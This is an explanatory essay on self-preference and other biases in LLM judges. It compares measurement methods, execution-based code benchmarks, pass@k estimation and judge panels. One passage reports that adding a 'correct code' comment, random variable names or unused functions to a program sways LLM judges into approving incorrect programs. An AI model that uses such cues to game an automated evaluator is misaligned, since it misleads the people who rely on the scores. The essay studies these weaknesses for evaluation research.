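*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces ground truth with a "gold judgment" for requests whose answers no program can check. The gold judgment is the majority verdict of three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The paper's DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus their win rate under the gold judgment.

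When Qwen2.5-72B judged pairs of its own and Llama 3.1-70B's answers, it underrated its own by the gold judges' standard. It gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judges gave it 54.5%, so its score was −2.2 percentage points. Without subtracting the gold judges' rate, Qwen would seem to favour itself slightly, because Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same pairs.

The measure rests on the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Wang and colleagues assumed that a judge sees each answer's true quality plus, for its own answer, a fixed or varying bonus. If d is how much better the judge's answer really is than its rival's, and b is the bonus, then

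P(judge picks its own answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b))

An unbiased judge has a bonus of b = 0. The score is the difference between the biased and unbiased probabilities, averaged over all questions. If the answers are equally good (d = 0) and b = 0.5, the judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50%, a score of 12 points. If the judge's answer is far better (d = 3), the same bonus raises the probability from 95.3% to 97.1%, a score of 1.8 points. The score can therefore be small even when the bias is substantial, if the two models are badly mismatched.

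Large models scored close to zero. When the untuned versions of Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.1-8B judged each other's answers, the 70B model scored 0.4 points and the 8B model scored 21.6. In a series of comparisons with Llama 3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1 and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7. These results are consistent with the finding that stronger models have higher harmful rates. The DBG score covers all comparisons, so a strong model can favour nearly all of its wrong answers and still score close to zero because it has so few of them.

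Random judging is a simpler explanation for the small models' high scores than self-preference. A weak model that deserves to win 8% of comparisons but picks winners at random will give itself a 50% win rate and score 42 points, which is almost exactly Qwen2.5-0.5B's score.

The gold judgments are imperfect too. People compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models and agreed with the gold judgment on 74 of them. The gold judges preferred the larger model 66% of the time and people preferred it 63% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 54 pairs by chance. Their overall win rates differed by only three points, which matters little for a score of 40 but is larger than most of the scores that Chen, Wang and colleagues reported for large models.

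### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

The coin-tossing judge is an extreme case of the second explanation. Roytburg and colleagues argued that a model that fails a question often judges answers to it badly, and that earlier studies had counted these errors as self-preference. Their argument starts by breaking the usual measure of bias into parts.

Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one. Let r be the average probability that it votes for itself in those cases, and h the same probability when its answer is the worse one. Then

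votes for itself = a × r + (1 − a) × h

Bias is the amount by which this exceeds a, the share of wins the judge deserves. Subtracting a and rearranging gives

bias = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − r)

The first part is the share of undeserved votes the judge gives itself, and the second is the share of deserved votes it fails to give itself. With a = 0.7, h = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the judge votes for itself with an average probability of 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78, which is 0.08 more than the 0.7 it deserves. The second formula gives the same result: 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08.

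A judge that tosses a coin has r = h = 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − a. It appears to favour itself by 0.4 if it deserves to win 10% of the time, and to disfavour itself by 0.2 if it deserves to win 70%. Neither number reflects a preference. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrated on h, the harmful part, and asked how high it would be if another model had written the wrong answer. Their control has four steps:

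1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a rival got right. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer, averaged over both orders.
2. Find other models that also got the question wrong.
3. Put one of their wrong answers in place of the judge's, keep the rival's right answer, and ask the same judge again.
4. Subtract the new probability from the old one. If there are several replacements, average their probabilities first.

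If a judge votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.60 and for two other wrong answers with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, which average 0.50, the excess is 0.10. A judge that merely cannot tell right answers from wrong ones should have an excess near zero. On tasks without right answers, an answer counts as wrong if outside judges preferred the rival's answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the designs of four earlier studies, including both studies by Chen's two groups and the summary experiment of Panickssery and colleagues. The table averages their results for each task, giving each judge equal weight:

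| Task | Results | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for others' wrong answers | Excess (points) | Results with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 11 | 39% | 37% | 2.0 | 2 |
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 11 | 49% | 42% | 6.9 | 7 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 11 | 33% | 28% | 4.4 | 7 |
| Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 38% | 32% | 6.6 | 5 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 3 | 32% | 27% | 4.8 | 3 |
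| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 3 | 35% | 24% | 11.0 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 3 | 33% | 35% | −2.5 | 1 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail, XSUM) | 4 | 48% | 69% | −20.7 | 0 |

On most tasks, judges were nearly as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer as for their own. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose gold-judgment score was 41.7. On everyday requests, it voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 49.8% and for other models' inferior answers with an average probability of 50.0%.

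The control also changes which models look biased. On code, Qwen2.5-3B voted for its own wrong programs most often, 50.1% of the time, but had no excess. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower rates, 25.8%, and the largest excess, 10.3 points. On MMLU, the excess rose steadily with size across the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. On mathematics, the average bias was small, but Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points, based on only 20 wrong answers.

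### The reversal on summaries

Summarization was the only task on which every judge voted more for other models' rejected work than for its own. GPT-4 gave its own inferior XSUM summaries an average probability of 47%, compared with 70% for the replacements. GPT-4 may have had good reason to prefer the replacements, so this gap doesn't show that it is biased against itself. GPT-5 labeled summaries inferior only by comparing them with the rival's. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's while still losing to the rival's.

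The control works best where an answer is simply right or wrong. Two inferior summaries can differ greatly in quality, and Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that their matching cannot measure how inferior each one is. The raw rates of 47% to 50% are still informative, because we would expect them from judges that could barely tell which summary GPT-5 would prefer.

### What the 89.6% figure measures

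The study's best-known number is 89.6%, but the paper describes it inconsistently. In the abstract, it appears to be the share of self-preference found in the results that remain statistically significant. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference explained by the judges' uncertainty. The conclusion instead reports the remaining 10.4% as the share of self-preference above the control, after 37,448 comparisons.

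The published tables match the introduction most closely. For each judge and task, Roytburg and colleagues calculated how far the rate of votes for the judge's own wrong answers falls when only the excess is counted:

reduction = (votes for own wrong answer − excess) / votes for own wrong answer

For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the reduction is (54.1 − 20.0) / 54.1, or 63%. The plain average of the 50 reductions on tasks other than summaries is 89.6%. Including the four summary results would raise it to 93.5%.

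This average makes the remaining bias look smaller and more uniform than it is. A negative excess counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so judges that favoured other models' wrong answers offset judges that favoured their own. Llama 3.2-3B's reduction on MMLU, for example, was 167%. The excess was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 results, and among those the average reduction was 75% and the average excess was 10 points. The calculation also counts every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as measured self-preference, although any imperfect judge will cast some of these votes. The 89.6% therefore reflects how often these judges make mistakes more than how much they favour themselves.

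### Mistaken belief or favouritism

Even the excess may come from judging error rather than a preference for the judge's own work. Suppose a judge answers 12 to a problem whose answer is 15, and another model answers 9. When the judge compares the two answers, it will probably repeat its mistake and vote for 12, whoever wrote it. The control would record this as an excess.

Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by repeating the swap using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, MMLU and code, the excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, stayed at about 12 for Qwen2.5-32B, and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3-70B. It was zero or negative for the other eight judges. Mistaken belief therefore cannot explain all of the excess in the first three models. Those models were also the three most accurate judges of MMLU answers and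 code in the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues.

The researchers also measured the judges' uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a vote is certain and highest when it is split 50–50. Judges that were more uncertain about their own wrong answers also tended to be more uncertain about other models' wrong answers (a correlation of 0.85). This fits the view that many of the votes were close to guesses, but it doesn't rule out bias, since a judge could be equally uncertain in both cases and still favor its own answer.

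### Why two studies of code disagree

The control left an average excess of only 4.4 points on code. Pombal and colleagues had judges predict whether programs would pass individual LiveCodeBench tests. They found that GPT-5 was 20 times as lenient towards its own failures as towards those of unrelated models. The two studies used different calculations, formats and models.

Roytburg and colleagues subtract one error rate from the other, while Pombal and colleagues divide them. The ratio depends partly on how good the judge is. A judge that wrongly approves half of other models' failures cannot have a ratio above 2, because it can approve at most all of its own. GPT-5 wrongly approved only 1.9% of other models' failures, so its ratio had room to reach 20. The choice of measure can even reverse the direction of a bias. In the medical study, the OpenAI model Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points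 less than other judges gave them, the most negative result of any judge, yet it ranked its own answers above 93.7% of their competitors. Ansari and colleagues preferred to compare ranks because a strict judge marks everyone down, including itself.

Putting both code studies into the same units removes much of the disagreement:

| Judges | Wrongly favoured or approved: own failures | Others' failures | Gap (points) | Average ratio |
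|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues: 11 Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models | 33% | 28% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Pombal and colleagues: 8 Qwen3, Llama 4 and Gemma 3 models | 44% | 37% | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Pombal and colleagues: GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B and two Claude models | 31% | 11% | 20.4 | 7.4 |

For the three families that appear in both studies, the results are close by either measure. The large effect comes from the OpenAI and Anthropic models, mostly OpenAI's two. Roytburg and colleagues tested none of these four models as judges. The 89.6% figure describes mostly small and medium-sized open models from 2024 and early 2025, so it cannot be applied to GPT-5. Calculated the same way, GPT-5's reduction on LiveCodeBench would be only 5%.

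The difference in format is unlikely to be the main cause. Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to choose between two programs, and that format produced more self-preference on IFEval. Format alone would therefore predict a larger bias in their study, but they found a smaller one. Another difference is that the judges in the main experiments on older models gave a verdict immediately, while GPT-5 could reason before answering.

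The choice of comparison matters more. Pombal and colleagues come closest to Roytburg and colleagues' control when they check tests that GPT-5 and one rival both failed. On those tests, GPT-5's ratio was lower than the original 20 but still far above the older models' average of 1.2. Matching had a smaller effect on medical answers. When Pombal and colleagues compared each model only with others of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38. Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, which removed its apparent bias.

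Judges seem to show more self-preference on programs that are hard to check. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on code was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of their own programs and 5.3 for the longest. Stronger models may also be more prone to self-preference, as the rising excess among the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU suggests. However, the four OpenAI and Anthropic models differ from the others in much more than strength.

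It is unclear whether GPT-5 approves its own failing programs because it favours their style or because it repeats the mistake it made when writing them. To find out, researchers would need to show it other models' programs that contain the same mistake, much as Roytburg and colleagues did with matching wrong answers for the older models.

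## The case for ranking models by running their code

Running every model's program against the same tests produces a ranking that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. An evaluator can therefore rank GPT-5 against its rivals without knowing whether GPT-5, as a judge, favours its own failing programs or only repeats its own mistakes.

### Why authorship cannot change a test result

The outcome of a test depends only on what the program returns, whether it crashes and how long it takes. If two programs return the same output for every input in a set of tests, and both finish in time, they pass exactly the same tests, no matter who wrote the programs or how different their code looks.

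Take HumanEval's problem about odd numbers in even positions. The short solution shown earlier picks out every second item of the list first. Codex's successful answer, which Chen and colleagues printed in the HumanEval paper, steps through all the numbered positions instead. Written out as a loop, its method looks like this:

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for position, number in enumerate(lst):
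        if position % 2 == 0 and number % 2 == 1:
            total += number
    return total
```

Both programs return 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1. An LLM judge might prefer the shorter one for its neatness, or the longer one because it resembles code the judge would write. A test checks only whether the output is 12. Comments and variable names cannot affect the result either, because Python discards comments before it runs a program, and renaming a variable throughout leaves the output unchanged.

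Tests therefore remove both self-preference and family preference, because the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste in code or its relation to the candidate. But the tests themselves can contain mistakes. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that execution-based methods depend heavily on the quality of the unit tests and work only for code that can run. A mistaken test can also favour one model over another. If a task doesn't mention empty lists and a test requires 0 for them, a model that usually returns 0 gains an advantage over one that usually raises an error. That advantage still comes from what the model's programs do, and evaluators who find the faulty test can correct it for every candidate at once.

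### From a model's reply to a score

Before evaluators can run a model's code, they have to extract it from the reply. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found that models rarely return only the requested function. They add explanations or alternative versions, so the researchers wrote a script that takes the first function in each reply.

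The program then runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, because generated code is often wrong and the public code that models learn from includes malicious programs. Chen and colleagues used a tool called gVisor, which gives the program an imitation of the host computer's resources instead of direct access to them. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment.

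Models usually see a few example inputs and outputs, but evaluators score their programs on hidden tests. If the scoring tests were visible, a program could pass by storing the expected outputs and looking them up. A developer can use the visible examples to choose among several attempts. Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems in APPS with a single attempt, and 22.8% when Chen and colleagues first discarded programs that failed the three examples printed with each problem.

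Each test has a time limit, partly because a faulty program may never stop. In programming contests the limit also forces competitors to find an efficient method. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds on APPS. Codex solved 3.2% of the hardest problems when given 1,000 attempts at each. It would have solved 5.9% if the researchers had counted programs that gave no wrong answers but ran out of time on at least one test.

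Comparing the output with a stored answer works only if there is a single right answer. Suppose the task is to find two items in a list that add up to 10. For the list 1, 9, 4, 6, both "1 9" and "4 6" are correct, and an evaluator who had stored the first pair would reject a program that found the second. Such tasks need a checker, a small program that verifies the answer's properties:

```python
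def check(numbers, a, b):
    return a in numbers and b in numbers and a + b == 10
```

This checker accepts either pair, but it has a bug: for the list 1, 9, 5 it also accepts "5 5", although the list contains only one 5. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by leaving out problems with several correct answers.

A program normally has to pass every test to count as correct. APPS also reported the share of tests passed, because so few programs passed them all, but Chen and colleagues ignored that figure. Partial marks can reward a program for very little, since one that always prints 0 passes every test whose answer is 0.

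For repairs to existing software, evaluators can use tests written by the project's developers. They run these tests on the code before and after the developers' repair and sort them into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the repair and passed after it, while pass-to-pass tests passed both times. The evaluators then apply the model's changes to the old code and run both groups. A model that changes nothing fails the fail-to-pass tests. In the SymPy example, a model that stopped the crash by making the function return 0 for every expression would probably fail the pass-to-pass tests. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. However, audits of SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, have found tests that reject correct repairs.

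### Counting successes over several attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Evaluators don't know p, the probability that a single program passes. They could draw k programs for each problem and record whether any of them passes, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number of programs, n, and counted how many passed. From that count, they calculated the probability that k programs picked at random from the n would include at least one that passed.

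Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k that can be picked from n programs. Since n − c programs failed, C(n − c, k) of these groups contain only failures. This gives the estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Any group of k programs is a set of k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over every possible group doesn't change that expected value. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by summing over all possible values of c.

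A tempting shortcut is to estimate p as c/n and put it into the first formula. The table compares the two methods for a model that produced 10 programs, 3 of which passed:

| k | Groups containing only failures | All groups | Estimated pass@k | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 21 | 45 | 0.533 | 0.510 |
| 5 | 21 | 252 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 8 | 0 | 45 | 1.000 | 0.942 |

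For k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. With only seven failures, every group of eight includes a success, so the estimate for k = 8 is 1. The shortcut gives lower figures because it allows the same failed program to be picked more than once.

A smaller case shows that the error comes from the shortcut. If a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass@2 is 0.75. When two programs are drawn, both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The estimates for these outcomes are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75 when weighted by how often each outcome occurs. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625 with the same weights.

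The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem, and the largest Codex model scored 28.8% on pass@1, 46.8% on pass@10 and 72.3% on pass@100. If all the problems had been equally hard, a pass@1 of 28.8% would imply a pass@10 of about 97%. The measured pass@10 is much lower because the problems differ greatly in difficulty. Chen and colleagues give three examples that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and extra attempts help little on the first or the last.

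A high pass@100 is of limited use to someone without tests, who cannot tell which of the 100 programs works. Many leaderboards therefore report pass@1. Jain and colleagues estimated it from ten answers per problem, while *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used one and turned off the random choice of words.

### Why benchmark designers did without a judge

When Chen and colleagues released HumanEval in 2021, the usual alternative to running code was to measure how closely its text matched a reference solution. They objected that a task has a huge number of correct programs, most of which look nothing like the reference. On four HumanEval problems picked at random, the similarity scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. The researchers' main argument for tests was that correct behaviour "is used by human developers to judge code", since software teams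 usually require new code to pass tests before accepting it. HumanEval's own tests were too few, and almost all models' scores fell when *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more.

LiveCodeBench addresses contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. Passing tests doesn't show whether a model worked out a program or memorised it. Jain and colleagues collected 511 problems published on three programming contest sites between May 2023 and May 2024, with an average of 17 tests each. Because every problem has a date, evaluators can test a model using only problems published after its training data ends. DeepSeek's 33B base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from one site, LeetCode, and almost none of those from September.

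Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench on four principles: new problems, a range of coding skills, good tests and balanced difficulty. None of these is about LLM judges, although the researchers did choose tasks with "clear and automated evaluation metrics". LeetCode doesn't publish its hidden tests, so they had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. A model therefore has some influence over what the tests cover, but it doesn't decide whether a particular program passes.

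*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2025) argues against LLM judges because "LLMs often favor their own answers over other LLMs", and because LLM and human judging "break down when scoring hard questions". It also describes GPT-4 wrongly rejecting a C++ program by an earlier GPT-4, an error that self-preference cannot explain. GPT-4 models did noticeably better on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LiveBench, and the researchers thought bias was the likely reason. However, the two benchmarks use different questions, so the gap could have other causes.

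LiveBench extends automatic scoring beyond code. Its 1,000 questions cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. For algebra, it uses the SymPy library to check whether a model's expression is equivalent to the correct one, even if it is written differently.

White and colleagues sometimes had to change a task so that it could be scored without a judge. Olympiad problems ask for proofs, which they didn't trust a language model to mark. They took correct proofs, removed some of the formulas and asked the models being tested to put them back in the right places. A program can score this by counting how many changes separate a model's order from the correct one. The researchers acknowledge that restoring formulas is much easier than writing a proof, and that some requests, such as writing a travel guide to Hawaii, have no ground truth to score against.

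IFEval applies the same idea to ordinary prose. Its 25 types of instruction include writing at least a given number of words, using an exact number of bullet points and ending with a set phrase. The evaluators run their own checking program, not anything the candidate wrote. LiveBench adopted 16 of the 25 types and dropped those that seemed unlike real requests, such as a ban on commas. Its instruction tasks ask candidates to summarise or rewrite news articles, but the score covers only the checkable instructions, so a poor summary that follows them gets full marks.

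### Judges compared with known answers

White and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on questions with known answers. It marked its own answers and those of Claude 3 Opus as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The questions came from three school mathematics contests and a set of zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, which person has which hobby.

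| Questions | Wrong verdicts on GPT-4-Turbo | Wrong verdicts on Claude | GPT-4-Turbo's score: true / judged | Claude's score: true / judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 (US) | 38% | 39% | 54% / 64% | 56% / 43% |
| AIME (US) | 21% | 10% | 14% / 36% | 7% / 17% |
| SMC (UK) | 35% | 29% | 71% / 59% | 59% / 53% |
| Zebra puzzles | 42% | 46% | 38% / 68% | 34% / 52% |

On the zebra puzzles, the judge did little better than a coin toss. White and colleagues presented the experiment as evidence of judging error, but the scores may also show self-preference. GPT-4-Turbo graded itself more generously than Claude on three of the four sets. On the AMC 12, Claude actually scored two points higher, but GPT-4-Turbo's grades put itself 21 points ahead. The percentages imply only about 17 to 50 questions per set, so these differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the study preliminary.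 Newer judges can also be far more accurate, as GPT-5 was on code in the rubric study by Pombal and colleagues.

Crupi and colleagues made a larger comparison on code. Eight models wrote Java and Python functions for CoderEval, a benchmark whose problems come with tests and a human solution. The models then judged 2,686 functions, including their own and the human ones. The researchers first checked the tests, and dropped 59 of the 460 problems because the human solution failed and another 27 because an empty or dummy function passed.

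The best judge, GPT-4-Turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also 50% of the wrong ones. In Python it was stricter, accepting only 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. Crupi and colleagues measured each judge's leniency towards each author as

bias coefficient = share of functions judged correct − share that pass the tests

If a judge approves 7 of 10 functions and only 4 pass, the coefficient is 0.3. Zero doesn't mean that the judge is accurate, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. The table gives the Java results for the five judges that the researchers considered most reliable, with a plain average over the seven other models:

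| Judge | Own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.36 |

Only GPT-4-Turbo clearly favoured its own code. The two CodeLlama models and DeepSeek Coder each overrated their own functions less than those of any other model. Crupi and colleagues called GPT-4-Turbo's self-preference minimal because a statistical test found a significant but negligible effect, but they ran it on the judge's raw verdicts without subtracting the code's test results. With those subtracted, GPT-4-Turbo overrated its own code by 15 percentage points more than other models' code, enough to matter on a leaderboard. The other four judges in the table gave GPT-4-Turbo's code an average coefficient of 0.29,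 close to what they gave the rest of the code, so it doesn't seem to have been unusually easy to overrate.

The figures for human code can't be positive, because all the human functions pass their tests and a judge can only underrate them. GPT-4-Turbo's −0.47 means that it rejected 47% of them. It rejected 28% of all correct Java functions, including the human ones, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the correct functions written by models. Judges may find human code less familiar, as Crupi and colleagues suggest. But difficulty could also explain part of the gap, because models probably solved mostly the easier problems, while the human solutions cover all of them.

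Crupi and colleagues also tested whether judges give the same verdict to programs that behave the same. They took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo had both approved and rewrote them without changing what they do, for instance by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-Turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be random, because a judge can give the same code different verdicts, and the researchers had selected functions that it approved the first time. A test suite would pass every rewrite that finished in time.

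When the researchers checked a sample of the judges' apparent errors by hand, they found that the judges had correctly rejected a few functions that were wrong but had passed the tests.

### Correct programs that judges reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave judges a task description and either a correct program or a version with a bug. They used more than 700 problems from three benchmarks, including HumanEval. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked the judge to explain a negative verdict and fix the code. These are the results on HumanEval:

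| Judge | Correct programs rejected: yes or no only | Correct programs rejected: with explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted: yes or no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 57% | 84% | 17% |

The longer prompt asked for more reasoning, which is a common way to improve a judge, but it made every judge reject more correct programs. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that judges gave for wrong rejections. In almost half, the judge claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the judge relied on requirements that the task didn't contain. To check whether a judge's complaint is justified, the researchers propose running both the original program and the judge's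 "fixed" version against tests.

Rejection rates were even higher on MBPP's short Python tasks, where GPT-4o rejected 36% of correct programs with the short prompt and 88% with the long one. Some MBPP descriptions are ambiguous, so a judge may reject a program that passes the tests because of a different but reasonable reading of the task.

The low acceptance of buggy programs may not hold when a judge ranks models, because a ranking depends on the mistakes the models actually make. Jin and Chen mostly used bugs that someone had deliberately inserted into correct code, and these seem easier to spot. GPT-4-Turbo caught at least 88% of the bugs that Crupi and colleagues inserted into correct functions, but it approved half of the wrong Java functions that models had written.

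### Comments, names and unused code

Jin and Chen didn't test whether judges treat authors differently. A judge that is equally harsh on every candidate might still rank them correctly, but the ranking is at greater risk if judges respond to features that vary between models. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested such features on contest programs in five languages. They chose 200 problems per language, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution, and changed the solutions in ways that didn't affect their results.

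Adding the comment "correct code" to Python programs made GPT-4o more likely to approve them, whether or not they were correct. Its accuracy rose from 85% to 92% on correct programs and fell from 63% to 51% on incorrect ones. Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, cutting its accuracy on correct programs to 61%. The "correct code" comment had a larger effect on Llama 3.1-70B, raising its approval rate for correct Python programs from 49% to 83%.

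Less obvious changes to the code also affected the verdicts. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random strings of 24 letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on incorrect Python programs fell from 64% to 52%. Gemini approved more of these programs even though people would probably find such names harder to follow. Adding eight unused functions lowered the figure to 47%. Telling Gemini to write test cases before giving a verdict reduced the average shift in accuracy on incorrect programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but the improvement on correct programs was only about one point, and Gemini's overall accuracy on unaltered code fell from 72% to 67%.

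The wording of the judge's prompt can have similar effects. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, left the code unchanged and added cues to the prompt, such as irrelevant material or a remark that one answer was a refined version. A distracting addition lowered a GPT judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two sets of unit tests from 77% to 63%. Accuracy rose when cues favoured the right answer and fell when they favoured the wrong one, in some settings by enough to change the ranking of models.

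Models are unlikely to label their programs "correct code" often, but their commenting habits differ. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's programs contained 19.5 times as much comment text as GPT-4's. A judge that responds to comments could therefore favour one of these models without recognising that model's work. Moon and colleagues removed the programmers' own comments before their experiments, so it remains unclear how strongly ordinary, accurate comments sway a judge.

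## The case for keeping LLM judges and correcting them

A test gives the same result whoever wrote the program, but it covers only what someone can specify in advance. Defenders of LLM judges argue that tests therefore miss most of what people ask models to do. They would rather measure and reduce the judges' biases than stop evaluating everything that cannot be run as code.

### What running the code leaves out

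A person who describes chest pain to a chatbot needs an answer that is accurate, easy to follow and urgent enough. No program can check all of that, so a person or an LLM has to read the answer. Evaluators can replace the request with one that a program can check, as LiveBench does, but then they don't measure how well the chatbot handles the original request.

Many requests also mix the two kinds of requirement. Chen, Wei and colleagues give the example of a persuasive essay, which a reader has to judge on its style of argument as well as its facts and logic. They expect the self-preference they measured on mathematics and code to appear in such tasks too. If they are right, evaluators can use tasks with known answers to find out how far to trust a judge on tasks without them.

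Even for code, a program can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects from SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes to existing code). For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it into the project and, if not, recorded whether it failed to fix the problem, broke other code or was badly written. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

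The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human developer would, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on their ability.

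METR's result shows that tests miss things maintainers care about, but not that an LLM judge would detect them. The judges that Jin and Chen studied also rejected many correct programs. The result therefore makes a stronger case for using a judge alongside tests, for qualities such as readability, than for replacing tests with one.

### Panels of judges

The best-known remedy is to combine the verdicts of several judges from different developers. If each judge favours only its own family, the others can outvote it. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues found that, across six datasets, a panel of three smaller models outperformed a single large judge and showed less bias towards its members' own answers, at less than a seventh of the cost.

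Pombal and colleagues measured the effect on self-preference directly, with a majority vote of five judges from five families. The table shows how many times as likely a judge, or the whole panel, was to wrongly approve a member's failures as those of unrelated models:

| Panel member | Code: member alone | Code: panel | IFEval: member alone | IFEval: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
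| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On code, the panel's ratio was significantly lower for every member except Qwen. On IFEval, none of the changes was significant.

GPT-5 has one vote in five, so the panel approves a failed test only if at least two other judges also approve it. The remaining ratio of 4.18 therefore cannot come from GPT-5's preference alone. The mistakes in GPT-5's programs are probably harder to spot than those in other models' programs. Gemma's and Llama's failing programs may contain more obvious mistakes, which could explain their low ratios.

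Voting works only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 6% of cases. Now suppose one case in ten fools all five, and their other errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong in about 11% of cases, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring that below 10%.

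Pombal and colleagues found such shared errors by looking at criteria that all twelve candidates had failed. The right verdict on these criteria is always "not met", so judges that agree more than they would by chance must be making the same mistakes. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.15 on code and 0.31 on IFEval, though the IFEval figure comes from only 60 cases.

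A standard formula shows what such correlation costs. If n judges' votes have an average correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Taking the 0.15 on code as a rough value for r, five judges are worth about three independent ones, and twenty are worth about five. Even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than seven.

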